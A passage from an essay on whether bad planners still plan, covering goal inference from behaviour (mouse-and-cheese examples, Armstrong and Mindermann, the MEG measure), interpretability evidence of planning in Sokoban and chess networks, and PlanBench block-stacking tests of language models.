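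This limit applies to the ability, and a long record of failures does not settle whether a creature has it. Fix distinguishes errors caused by a defect in the ability from outside interference, such as a tornado that ends a walk. A good planner in a place full of tornadoes might never complete a plan. The limit also applies only to organisms, because Fix holds that only they have capacities in the required sense. On his account, a chess program presumably could not make a mistake. Anyone who wants to extend the argument to machines has to reject that restriction, perhaps by letting a designer's purpose set the standard.

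The same question arises about prediction, which the stricter readings of "formulate" require. It is unclear whether a system is still predicting if *none* of its predictions has anything to do with what happens. Consider three versions of the vacuum-cleaning robot:

- The first has one false belief, that sucking in B cleans both squares. Its other predictions are right.
- The second has left and right reversed throughout its model. Nearly all its predictions about movement are wrong, but they change with its actions in an orderly way, and swapping two labels would correct them.
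- The third produces its "predictions" with a random-number generator. They do not depend on the floor or on the action it is considering.

The first robot predicts badly, and it seems right to say the same of the second, since its model still has the structure of the robot's world. The third only appears to predict. Its numbers are no more connected with the floor than with tomorrow's weather, just as the random robot arm was no more connected with one goal than with another. If it ranks its plans by those numbers, its comparison of them has no content.

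Someone could object that a stopped clock still shows a time, although its hands no longer track anything. That seems correct, because its maker built it to keep time and it once did, or would have if it had worked. A dial painted on a wall does not show the wrong time in the same sense. So a prediction can depend on a past link with the world, or on a mechanism that would work in other conditions. A traveller who memorised a railway timetable the day before the company abolished it will miss every connection. But she has still planned her journey, because her predictions come from a timetable that would have made them true a day earlier.

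## The mouse in the maze: inferring goals from poor behaviour

Bad planners in general are hard to interpret, like the man who leaves his umbrella at home because he wants to stay dry. A system that aims at a goal and fails to reach it still meets the criterion, but an observer who sees only the failures may have little reason to think it has that goal, or any goal.

AI researchers have studied the problem mathematically, often using the example of a mouse and a piece of cheese. Suppose a mouse starts each trial in the middle of a short corridor, with the cheese equally likely to be at either end. The mouse can smell where the cheese is and can go toward it or away from it. The mouse always goes toward it, which seems to show that it wants the cheese.

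### Three mice that behave alike

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the explanation of behaviour into two parts. A reward function gives each action in each situation a number, which is higher the more the agent likes it. A planner, in their broad sense, is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function together explain the mouse if they produce the policy that it actually follows. At least three such pairs do:

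| Mouse | Reward for going toward the cheese | Reward for going away | Planner | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, wants cheese | 1 | 0 | Take the action with the higher reward | Goes toward the cheese |
| Anti-rational, hates cheese | 0 | 1 | Take the action with the lower reward | Goes toward the cheese |
| Habitual, no preference | 0 | 0 | Go toward the cheese, whatever the rewards | Goes toward the cheese |

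(Armstrong and Mindermann give the anti-rational agent rewards of −1 and 0, which put the actions in the same order.)

Nobody could tell by watching whether the mouse is rational and chooses perfectly, anti-rational and chooses as badly as possible, or habitual and doesn't choose at all.

Watching the mouse for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that policy. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the rewards and always produces the policy. The mouse's behaviour is therefore compatible with any goal, including meeting an owl.

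A keeper who wants to give the mouse what it wants, but can't tell whether it loves or hates cheese, may be completely wrong to bring more and equally wrong to take it away. Tossing a coin to decide would be wrong half the time. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever a helper does, the loss is at least half the largest possible under some reward function.

One method of modelling an agent as rational is a further problem for the criterion, because it makes every agent a perfect planner. The method assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. If the mouse took a wrong turn at the same corner every day, this reward function would imply that it wanted to turn there, so the turn would not count as a mistake.

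### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as Legg and Hutter do, by the length of the shortest program, and argue that the principle fails here.

Running a planner on a reward function gives the policy, and the instruction to do so is short, so no pair of planner and reward function can be much simpler than the policy it produces. The explanation that the agent acts from habit is hardly longer than the policy, since it adds only "ignore the rewards". The explanation that the agent wants exactly what it does is nearly as short. Both are therefore about as simple as an explanation can get.

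The rational explanation is shorter than the anti-rational one by only two minus signs, one for the rewards and one for the planner. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so such a small difference gives little reason to believe that the mouse likes cheese.

For people, the explanation we would consider correct is probably much longer than these, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. Armstrong and Mindermann support this conjecture with evidence but do not prove it. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and sometimes change their own minds.

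The conjecture is open to doubt because the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might work by storing what the person wants and planning how to get it. The habitual explanation would then contain the correct planner and reward function plus an instruction to ignore the rewards, which would make it slightly longer than the correct explanation. This gives some reason to reject the habitual explanation, but not the anti-rational one, which differs from the correct explanation by only two minus signs.

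Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer must add what they call normative assumptions, about which reward functions are likely or what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Observation alone can't supply these. They point out that people routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and that these judgements often agree, so people must share some such assumptions. Natural selection would not favour rational mice over anti-rational ones, because a mouse with both its desires and its planner reversed eats exactly as much as a rational one.

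### A score for goal-directedness

A more modest question is how much it helps us predict the mouse's behaviour to assume that it is trying to reach the cheese. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) takes this question from Dennett and proposes a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) to answer it.

The calculation starts with a possible goal, written as a utility function, which here does the same job as a reward function. For every level of success that an agent could have, from the worst to the best, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible. They then find which of these policies best predicts the mouse, and compare its predictions with blind guessing. They include every level of success so as not to assume that only optimal agents are goal-directed, which suits a criterion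 that accepts bad planners. In slightly simplified notation, the score is

MEG(π) = max over π* of E[ Σ ( ln π*(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

- π is the mouse's actual policy, and E is the average over what happens when the mouse follows it.
- π* is one of the policies that are as random as possible for their level of success.
- π*(d | s) is the probability that π* gives to the mouse's actual choice d in situation s.
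- n is the number of available actions, so 1/n is the probability that a blind guess gives to each.
- Σ adds up the results if there are several decisions, and ln is the natural logarithm, which gives a score in units called nats.

For a single choice with rewards of 1 and 0, each π* goes toward the cheese with probability e^β/(e^β + 1). The number β (beta) measures how strongly the rewards influence the choice. The policy goes toward the cheese half the time at β = 0, almost always at large positive values, and almost never at large negative values.

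Take a mouse that heads for the cheese 90% of the time. The best predictor also does so 90% of the time, which makes β about 2.2. Its average log-probability is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or about −0.325. Blind guessing gets ln 0.5, or about −0.693. The difference is 0.368, so the mouse scores about 0.37 nats. The same calculation gives the other scores:

| How often the mouse heads for the cheese | Score in nats |
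|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and evidence accumulates over trials, so even a score of 0.02 can add up. If a mouse heads for the cheese in six trials out of ten, that record is only 1.2 times as probable under a 60% tendency toward the cheese as under a coin toss. With sixty out of a hundred, the ratio is about 7.5. With nine out of ten, the record is already about 40 times as probable under a 90% tendency as under a coin toss. A weak tendency toward a goal can therefore be detected, but it takes many more trials than a strong one.

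The last two rows of the table look odd because a mouse that always flees the cheese gets the same score as one that always approaches it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and say it fits the idea of measuring how unlikely the performance is to be an accident. For anyone who disagrees, they suggest making the score negative when the policy does worse than chance, which would give the fleeing mouse −0.69. They keep the unsigned version for simplicity.

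The variant does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because it relies on the assumption that a mouse running toward cheese wants it, which is the kind of normative assumption they say observers must make. Prediction doesn't require this assumption, since the rational and anti-rational explanations predict the same behaviour. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* draws a corresponding distinction between using Dennett's stance to predict people and looking for their preferences in order to satisfy them.

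### Which kinds of failure lower the score

The score depends on the mouse's choices, not on whether it gets the cheese. If the floor is icy, a mouse may always choose the correct direction but slip to the wrong end 45% of the time. It gets the cheese in only 55% of trials but still scores the full 0.69, because it makes the best available choice every time.

A mouse that always turns right is just as predictable, but it scores zero for wanting cheese. Since the cheese is on the left half the time, this mouse goes toward it as often as away from it. The measure can therefore distinguish an interest in cheese from a habit of turning right, but not from a habit of following the smell of cheese.

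Consistent mistakes are a bigger problem for the measure. Suppose a mouse wants cheese that is in one of three tunnels, but it misreads the smell and always enters the same wrong tunnel for each position of the cheese. The policy that best predicts this mouse avoids the cheese and picks at random between the other two tunnels. The mouse scores ln 3 − ln 2, or about 0.41, out of a possible 1.10. The signed variant gives −0.41, as if the mouse were avoiding the cheese. The measure treats errors as random noise around a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this assumption too strong for people because human errors are often systematic. A planner with a wrong world model also makes systematic errors.

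In an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, a simulated agent had to cross a grid beside a cliff, in a wind that sometimes blew it toward the edge. Its score for the intended goal fell quickly as its performance got worse, from 2.4 when it acted at random 10% of the time to 0.2 at 50%. In a second experiment, every agent behaved optimally, but the score was 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 16.8 when it covered three squares. Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that an agent is aiming at it, because more policies reach it by accident.

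The score therefore can't serve as a measure of how well a system plans, or of how much it wants something. A low score may mean a weak goal, a clumsy planner or an easy task. (Everitt and colleagues later tried to measure language models' willingness to use an ability separately from the ability itself.)

### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It begins with three variations on the mouse example.

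In one case, the maze contains no cheese. Every strategy is then as good as any other, so wandering at random is optimal. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that the definition makes any agent goal-directed toward anything outside its influence. The formula doesn't imply this, since the score is zero whenever an agent's decisions can't affect the utility, as MacDermott and colleagues prove. Rajcic and Søgaard concede the zero score in a footnote, but reply that because zero is the highest score available, all behaviours are equally goal-directed toward the missing cheese. This is true only in the sense that they all score zero.

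A hungry mouse might search an empty maze carefully, corridor by corridor, because it wants cheese and believes there is some. It would still score zero for goal-directedness. But if the mouse works out a search plan, it is formulating actions toward a goal it can't reach, which the criterion allows. The score is therefore wrong as a description of the mouse, even though it is correct as a measure of the evidence. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence isn't necessarily a lack of goal-directedness.

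In the second variation, a stone replaces the mouse. It can't move, so random and optimal behaviour are again the same. The stone scores zero, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the formula may already handle this case.

Their strongest example is the black hole, which replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If the only outcome in the model is whether the mouse falls in, every policy scores zero. If the model also records which side it fell in from, a mouse that always goes left gets the maximum score for the goal of falling in from the left. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the verdict depends on how the modeller describes the world. MacDermott and colleagues agree that the choice of variables matters a great deal. If a system's own actions count as possible goals, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score.

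A related difficulty is how finely to describe the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. New trials could separate some of these, for instance by offering bread, but there is always a more detailed goal that the trials so far haven't ruled out. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that adding a second mouse makes the calculation harder, because each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do. The methods they review for such cases quickly require too much computation to be practical.

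These are serious limits on a general-purpose measure, but they don't all count against the criterion. The criterion requires only that a system work toward *some* goal, so it may not matter whether the mouse wants this cheese or any cheese, as long as the mouse works out how to get it.

### Would the mouse act differently?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose testing whether a system is an agent by changing the effects of its actions. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy in response. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

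Their mouse stands on ice between two squares. It ends up on the square it chooses 75% of the time and slips to the opposite one 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. Choosing right now gives 0.30 and choosing left gives 0.70. A mouse that wants the cheese, and has had enough trials to learn about the change, will start choosing left in order to end up on the right. A mouse that runs right from habit will not.

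The test rules out simple habits, which watching the mouse in an unchanged maze could not. But the anti-rational mouse that hates cheese would also switch to the left, since it picks whatever is most likely to get it the cheese. A more complex habit could also include the switch, through a rule such as "after many slips, run the other way". Like the noughts-and-crosses table, a habit with an entry for every situation could pass any test of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer knows how the mouse responds to every change in the ice.

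A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching on the heater as the room got colder, even if someone had converted the heater into a cooler. Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the conversion, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. They make a similar point about systems that learn by trial and error. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the finished policy generally doesn't, because training has stopped.

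A system can fail the test and still formulate actions. If tournament organisers change how knights move and nobody updates a chess program, it will go on composing and comparing moves under the old rules, like the traveller with the outdated timetable. Kenton and colleagues require that the agent be aware of the change, which for the chess program presumably means that someone edits its stored rules. Its moves would then change. It's less clear how anyone could inform a trained neural network of the change, since it may not store the rules in any obvious place.

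The definition requires the new policy to be different but not necessarily good. Kenton and colleagues also prove that their procedure correctly identifies which parts of a system make decisions and what those decisions are for, but the proof assumes that every agent responds to every change with the best possible policy. The theorem therefore does not cover a mouse that adapts too slowly or in the wrong direction. Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models is likewise limited to competent agents.

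### Agency relative to a frame

Kenton and colleagues' procedure also depends on how someone models the system. They distinguish ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, from "mechanisms", such as how slippery the ice is. MacDermott and colleagues object that nothing determines which variables are mechanisms, and that the procedure finds an agent in one version of the mouse example but not in another with essentially the same causes.

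Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, draw a general conclusion from such cases: whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame, a set of choices that the observer has to make first. They list four conditions of agency and argue that each requires such a choice. Applied to the mouse, the conditions are these:

- Individuality: the mouse has a boundary. An observer could draw it around the mouse alone, or around the mouse and the trainer who taught it the maze.
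- Source of action: the mouse's movements originate in the mouse. Whether they do depends on which causes the observer includes in the model.
- Goals: the mouse has goals that regulate what it does. Any behaviour fits some goal, so the observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- Adaptivity: the mouse adjusts its actions to what it perceives. If it turns left when the cheese is on the left and right when it's on the right, one observer may call this adapting, and another may call it a single fixed rule.

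They cite Armstrong and Mindermann's paper among the attempts to find a suitable principle for attributing goals. They add that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C seems to have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and say that a formal proof has yet to be worked out. The argument convincingly shows that choices are needed, but it is harder to accept their description of these choices as "arbitrary". A passenger's speed depends on whether one measures it relative to the train or to the ground, but after that choice the speed is a matter of fact, and for most purposes one choice is clearly more useful. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, mentioning predictive power as one possible principle. If some frames are better than others for a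 given purpose, then not all verdicts about agency are equally good.

Applying the criterion requires at least one such choice anyway, because whether the noughts-and-crosses table meets it depends on whether the system includes the program that computed the table. But whoever applies the criterion can specify the system and then examine it.

### From what an observer can infer to what a system is

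These limits on inference don't by themselves show a limit on what goals or plans a system has. Three robot mice could be built differently and all go toward the cheese. The first stores the number 1 for the cheese and 0 for the empty end, predicts where each move will take it, and picks the move that leads to the higher number. The second stores 0 for the cheese and 1 for the empty end, makes the same predictions, and picks the move that leads to the lower number. The third has a smell sensor wired to its wheels so that it turns toward the cheese. As with the two noughts-and-crosses programs, an observer can't tell the mice apart by what they do, but a technician who opens them can see that the first two predict and compare results and the third doesn't.

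Looking inside the robots is less helpful for working out what they want. The robot that picks the lower number might be an anti-rational cheese-hater, but an engineer would more naturally say that its numbers measure how bad each option is, rather than how good, and that it wants the cheese as much as the first robot does. Perhaps nothing in the machine determines which description is correct. This matters little for the criterion, because either way the robot has compared courses of action against a goal.

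Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that internal evidence can reveal more about an agent's goals than behaviour can. In an appendix, they imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls rather than folds against Bob. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to lose, to flatter Bob, and have judged from his confident play that he will probably win. The paper gives a short program for each version. Both programs make the same call, but anyone who reads them can see the difference, provided that names such as "cards" and "win" mean what they appear to mean.

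Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system solves the problem. Different mechanisms can implement the same goal, and part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse looks for cheese but represents it only as something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks of sorting points into groups, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals in general, because sorting points isn't much like pursuing a goal, and they concede that the classifiers may have been unsuited to the job.

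Their broader conclusion, that measuring goal-directedness reveals no objective, underlying property of a system, requires a philosophical premise. Someone who follows Dennett may hold that having a goal is nothing more than behaving in a way that the goal helps to predict. If so, when two goals predict all possible behaviour equally well, there is no fact about which one the system really has. Block's conversation machine is a reason to reject the corresponding view of intelligence, and supporters of a process definition already agree with Block. They therefore have to look inside the system to find out how it arrives at its actions, which is difficult with a trained neural network because its parts have no labels such as "cards" and "win".

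## The Sokoban network: finding plans inside a trained system

Researchers can sometimes work out what the parts of a trained neural network stand for, even though the parts come without labels. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this for a network that solves Sokoban puzzles in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They concluded that the network plans its moves, although nobody had programmed it to.

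### The puzzle and the network

Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. In the version Bush and colleagues used, a player on an 8×8 grid has to get four boxes onto four targets. The player pushes a box by walking into it but can't pull it, so a box pushed into a corner without a target stays there and the level is lost. In general, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, like planning in the STRIPS format.

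The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each of its three memory layers is an 8×8 grid that lines up with the board and holds 32 numbers for every square. The network updates this memory three times before each move, and Bush and colleagues call each update a tick.

The network learned by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they tend to lead to reward. It received 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. After 250 million steps of practice, it solved 97.3% of levels it had not trained on. The method is "model-free", which means nobody gave the network an explicit world model or a procedure for searching through moves.

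DRC networks solve more of the difficult levels if researchers make them stand still for a few steps at the start. This suggests that they use the time to plan, but behaviour alone can't establish whether they do, as the noughts-and-crosses programs showed.

### Three conditions for planning

Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it meets three conditions:

- It forms plans.
- It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
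- The plans influence what it does.

The first two conditions come close to the third reading of "formulate", and adding the last condition gives roughly the fourth reading. None of the conditions requires the predictions to be correct or the plans to work.

### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network might store its plan as a map. For each square, they looked for two pieces of information: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

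Bush and colleagues looked for this information with linear probes, which are very simple classifiers. For each of the five values, a probe multiplies the 32 numbers stored for a square by that value's 32 weights and adds up the products. It then picks the value with the highest total. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes of play, using the player's later moves as the correct answers, and tested them on 1,000 others.

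A probe that always answered "never" would be right about most squares, so simple accuracy would be misleading. Bush and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines two proportions: how many of the probe's "up" answers are correct, and how many of the true "up" squares it finds. Averaging the scores for the five values gives each equal importance, and 1 is perfect. As a baseline, they trained probes on the board itself instead of the network's memory. These are the averages, with the second layer representing the memory:

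| What the probe reads | Player's steps | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| One square of the memory | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| A 3×3 patch of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| A 3×3 patch of the memory | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The single-square baseline is easy to beat, because an empty square reveals little about which way a box will leave it. The 3×3 comparison is fairer, and probes that read the memory still do much better. Reading a larger patch of the memory helps only slightly, which suggests that the network stores most of the information about each square at that square.

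A probe could in principle work out the route itself instead of finding it in the network, but the single-square probe, with only 160 weights, has little capacity to do so. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) guards against the same problem in language models by decoding all the steps of a plan at once, so that the decoder can't use earlier steps to work out later ones.

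Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of its next ten actions. Probes for such a list did only slightly better than the baseline, even though they took a whole layer of the memory as input. The plan therefore seems to be a set of routes on a map rather than a numbered list of moves.

### Watching the plan take shape

A stored route could be a habit rather than a plan, so Bush and colleagues decoded the memory after successive ticks to see how the routes formed. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met, and several grew at once.

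Some routes also changed in ways that suggest evaluation. In one level, the decoded plan first sent a box down a corridor, the shortest way to a target. The box would have blocked the corridor and cut the player off from another box. Within a few ticks, the plan changed to a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, the plan sent two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them.

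These examples are pictures of levels that Bush and colleagues designed, and the researchers call this evidence qualitative. It shows that the network replaces bad routes, and they infer from this that the network predicted the consequences. Evaluation is therefore the least directly supported of the three conditions.

A more systematic experiment used a corridor with a box and a target at its far end, a second target in its entrance, and another box beside that target. Pushing the nearer box onto the nearer target earned a point immediately but sealed the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the network needed no extra time when the corridor was two squares long, two steps of standing still when it was ten, and three when it was fourteen. This increase is what one would expect if a search had to spread back from the far end before the network could detect the problem, but not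 if the network were using a lookup table.

### Writing a different plan into the network

Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is in the network. The network might not use its plan, just as the vacuum-cleaning robot might not use its ranking. To find out whether the network uses its plan, someone has to change the plan and nothing else.

Bush and colleagues did this with the probes' own weights. They left the board unchanged and replaced g with g + w, where g is the 32 numbers at a square and w is the probe's weights for "left". This raises the probe's total for "left" by the sum of the squares of the weights, so the memory represents "left" more strongly at that square.

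They tried this on 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and on 200 in which one box could take a short or a long route to its target. Left alone, the network chose the short route. The intervention wrote "never" along the short route and wrote a direction at the start of the long one. It counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, Bush and colleagues added random numbers of a similar overall size. The table gives the success rates for interventions on each layer:

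| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random numbers | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random numbers | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

These experiments are the evidence that the decoded plan affects the network's behaviour. If the plan were a by-product with no such effect, rewriting it should not have made the network follow the new plan. Disturbing the memory with random numbers could also send the player the long way, but did so much less often. The evidence is weakest for boxes in the first layer, where the difference is about 25 percentage points and the control results varied a lot.

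Writing in "never" may simply have made the network avoid the marked squares, and the interventions were less successful without it, especially for the player's route. But Bush and colleagues wrote in only the first direction of the long route, so the network had to work out most of it. In the examples they show, the plan decoded four steps later follows the long route.

The same technique could improve the network's play. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels with a corridor like the one above, and the network solved none of them without extra time. When they wrote in either a step into the corridor or a push that moved the nearer box out of the way, the network could solve levels it otherwise failed, though the result depended on which layer they changed.

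### Support from later work on Sokoban

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) had already found signs of planning in a DRC network that they trained themselves. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, they describe a representation that affected the network's actions and predicted them about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the player sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level. This seemingly wasteful circling gives the network more ticks to improve its plan.

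Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism. They found that the network's memory represents future moves directly, so they can be read without a probe. Each layer stores 32 numbers at every square, one per channel, and many channels represent movement in one direction. A high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Of the 96 channels, they classified 59 as carrying the plan. When they erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the proportion of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to a random 37 of the plan channels lowered it by 41.3%.

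The weights between these channels extend a route square by square and encode how each move changes a position. Taufeeque and colleagues describe these weights as part of a learned model of the game. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase its last few steps so an alternative can form. When routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

This supports the claim about evaluation much more firmly than pictures of changing routes do. It also shows how the network's method differs from a textbook planner's. Competing pieces of routes strengthen and weaken until one set remains, so the network doesn't need to produce complete plans and rank them. Whether this is "comparing" in the sense of the third reading is debatable, but the network does eliminate routes because of where they lead. All three Sokoban studies share one author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso,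 so they are not fully independent, but the 2025 study found the same kind of mechanism in four more networks.

### Plans with mistakes in them

The decoded plans often contain mistakes. One lacks an arrow that the route needs, and others have a few arrows pointing the wrong way. Bush and colleagues report such mistakes even in examples they selected because at least one layer had a complete plan. The plans for boxes contain far fewer mistakes than those for the player's steps. Nearly all the mistakes disappear later in the level, so Bush and colleagues think most are intermediate stages of planning.

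Some of the flaws may come from the probes, which decode plans imperfectly, but others clearly come from the network. In the corridor levels that the network fails, the decoded plan pushes the nearer box into the entrance, and the player then makes that move. In another test, the researchers removed a wall during play to open a shorter route. The network sometimes switched to it and sometimes kept to the longer one.

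Bush and colleagues count all of this as planning. They also found similar evidence of plans in a one-layer DRC network that solved just 84.9% of new levels, so their tests don't require the plans to be good.

### Could the test find a very bad planner?

The probes are trained on what the player goes on to do, not on the correct solution, which helps them detect plans even when the plans are bad. Suppose a network planned to push every box into the nearest corner, and did so. It would solve almost no puzzles, but a probe could learn to read its plans as well as an expert's, because the plans would match the behaviour.

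The method would have more trouble with a network that did not carry out its plans. If a network always planned to push boxes through walls, the boxes would never move. The correct answer for their squares would always be "never", and the probe would learn to indicate that the network had no plan to move them. If the network also made some possible plans and represented them in the same way, a probe trained on those could detect the impossible ones too. Bush and colleagues did something similar when they gave the network levels with no player on the board. Their probes still found routes from boxes to targets, although the network could not carry them out.

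A network that kept revising its plan would also be hard to read, since its plan at one moment would be a poor guide to its later behaviour. Something like this may have happened when Bush and colleagues trained a DRC network on a simplified version of Pac-Man, in which the player eats food in a maze and avoids ghosts. The probe for the player's future steps found little. They got better results when they limited the probe to the next 16 steps, and the network seemed to rewrite large parts of its plan as it played. They suspect that even the limited probe only approximated what the network was planning.

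The rest of the procedure also favours competent planners. Bush and colleagues test for evaluation by looking for bad plans that the network avoids or improves, so they might miss a network that evaluates its plans but consistently prefers the worse ones. They also count an intervention as successful only if the player completes the level, which a very poor planner might never do. A looser rule would require only that the player follow the new route.

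The F1 score of the network's decoded plan measures how closely the plan matches what the player later does, not how good the plan is. When the network stands still at the start of a level, this score rises from tick to tick, and Bush and colleagues interpret the rise as the plan getting better. But it would rise in the same way if the network were settling on a bad plan.

The method therefore requires a fairly stable link between the network's plans and its behaviour, but the plans need not succeed. It can confirm that a bad planner plans if the planner usually acts on its plans. If the probes find nothing, the network may still be planning, either too erratically for the probes to detect or using concepts that the researchers did not think to look for.

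### Look-ahead in a chess network

An earlier study of chess depended much more on good play. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. The engine normally combines the network with a search program, but they removed the search and had the network choose each move in a single pass. Without search, the network still plays well, with a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

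In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. To test whether the network represents the rook's move before playing the knight's, Jenner and colleagues also ran it on a slightly altered position. They then copied what it had stored for one square in the altered position into its processing of the original. Across their puzzles, doing this for the square where the player's second move would end (h4 in the example) reduced the average probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. Doing it for the most influential of the squares with no obvious role had a smaller effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

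One component of the network seems to carry information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could read the player's next move from the network with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

This is strong evidence that the network represents and uses future moves, but not that it compares alternatives. Jenner and colleagues studied one line of play at a time and say they did not test whether the network compares lines. Cruz's *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves and has information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also finds that the network's look-ahead varies a lot between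 positions.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version of it did not. They reasonably discarded the network's failures, because their method looks for the best line of play. A network that gets a puzzle wrong may be considering some other line, which would be hard to find without knowing what it was. But with this filter, a network that looked ahead and always chose badly would have left them with no puzzles to study.

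*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analyses on puzzles it calls "forgotten" to test whether look-ahead breaks down there or works normally until something else overrides it. According to its subtitle, "learned priors", or tendencies left by training, override look-ahead. If that is right, the network still works out where its moves lead in those cases, but it fails the condition that its plans influence what it does.

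## Language models on planning tests: invalid plans and plans on request

The Sokoban and chess networks played well, but the plans inside them were hard to find. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write out a plan for anyone who asks, but until recently most of their plans for simple block-stacking problems would have failed.

### Block-stacking in words

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a set of tests based on the problems that planning programs solve. The best-known part has 600 problems about rearranging three to five blocks. Each prompt explains in ordinary English that the model can pick up a block, put it down, stack it on another block or take it off another block. The prompt also lists the rules, such as holding only one block at a time, and usually gives one solved example before the new problem. A program translates the model's answer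 into formal notation, and a validator called VAL checks whether every action is possible and whether the plan ends with the goal achieved.

In one sample problem, the red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, planned to put yellow on the table, put red on the table, and then stack orange on red. Moving red was unnecessary, so the plan took six actions instead of four (lifting a block and setting it down count separately). VAL accepted it because the basic test requires only a valid plan.

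A separate test requires an optimal plan, so the same six actions would fail. GPT-4 solved 206 of the 600 problems in the basic test and 198 in the stricter one. The prompts differed slightly, but the figures suggest that GPT-4 usually failed because its plan was invalid, and rarely because it included wasted moves.

PlanBench also includes a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but changes the names. Picking up a block becomes "attack", stacking it becomes "overcome", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". Another version uses random strings of characters as names. The disguise makes no difference to an ordinary planning program, which does not use the meanings of the names. Drew McDermott introduced such disguises at the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs did not depend on special knowledge of a problem.

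### Results up to 2024

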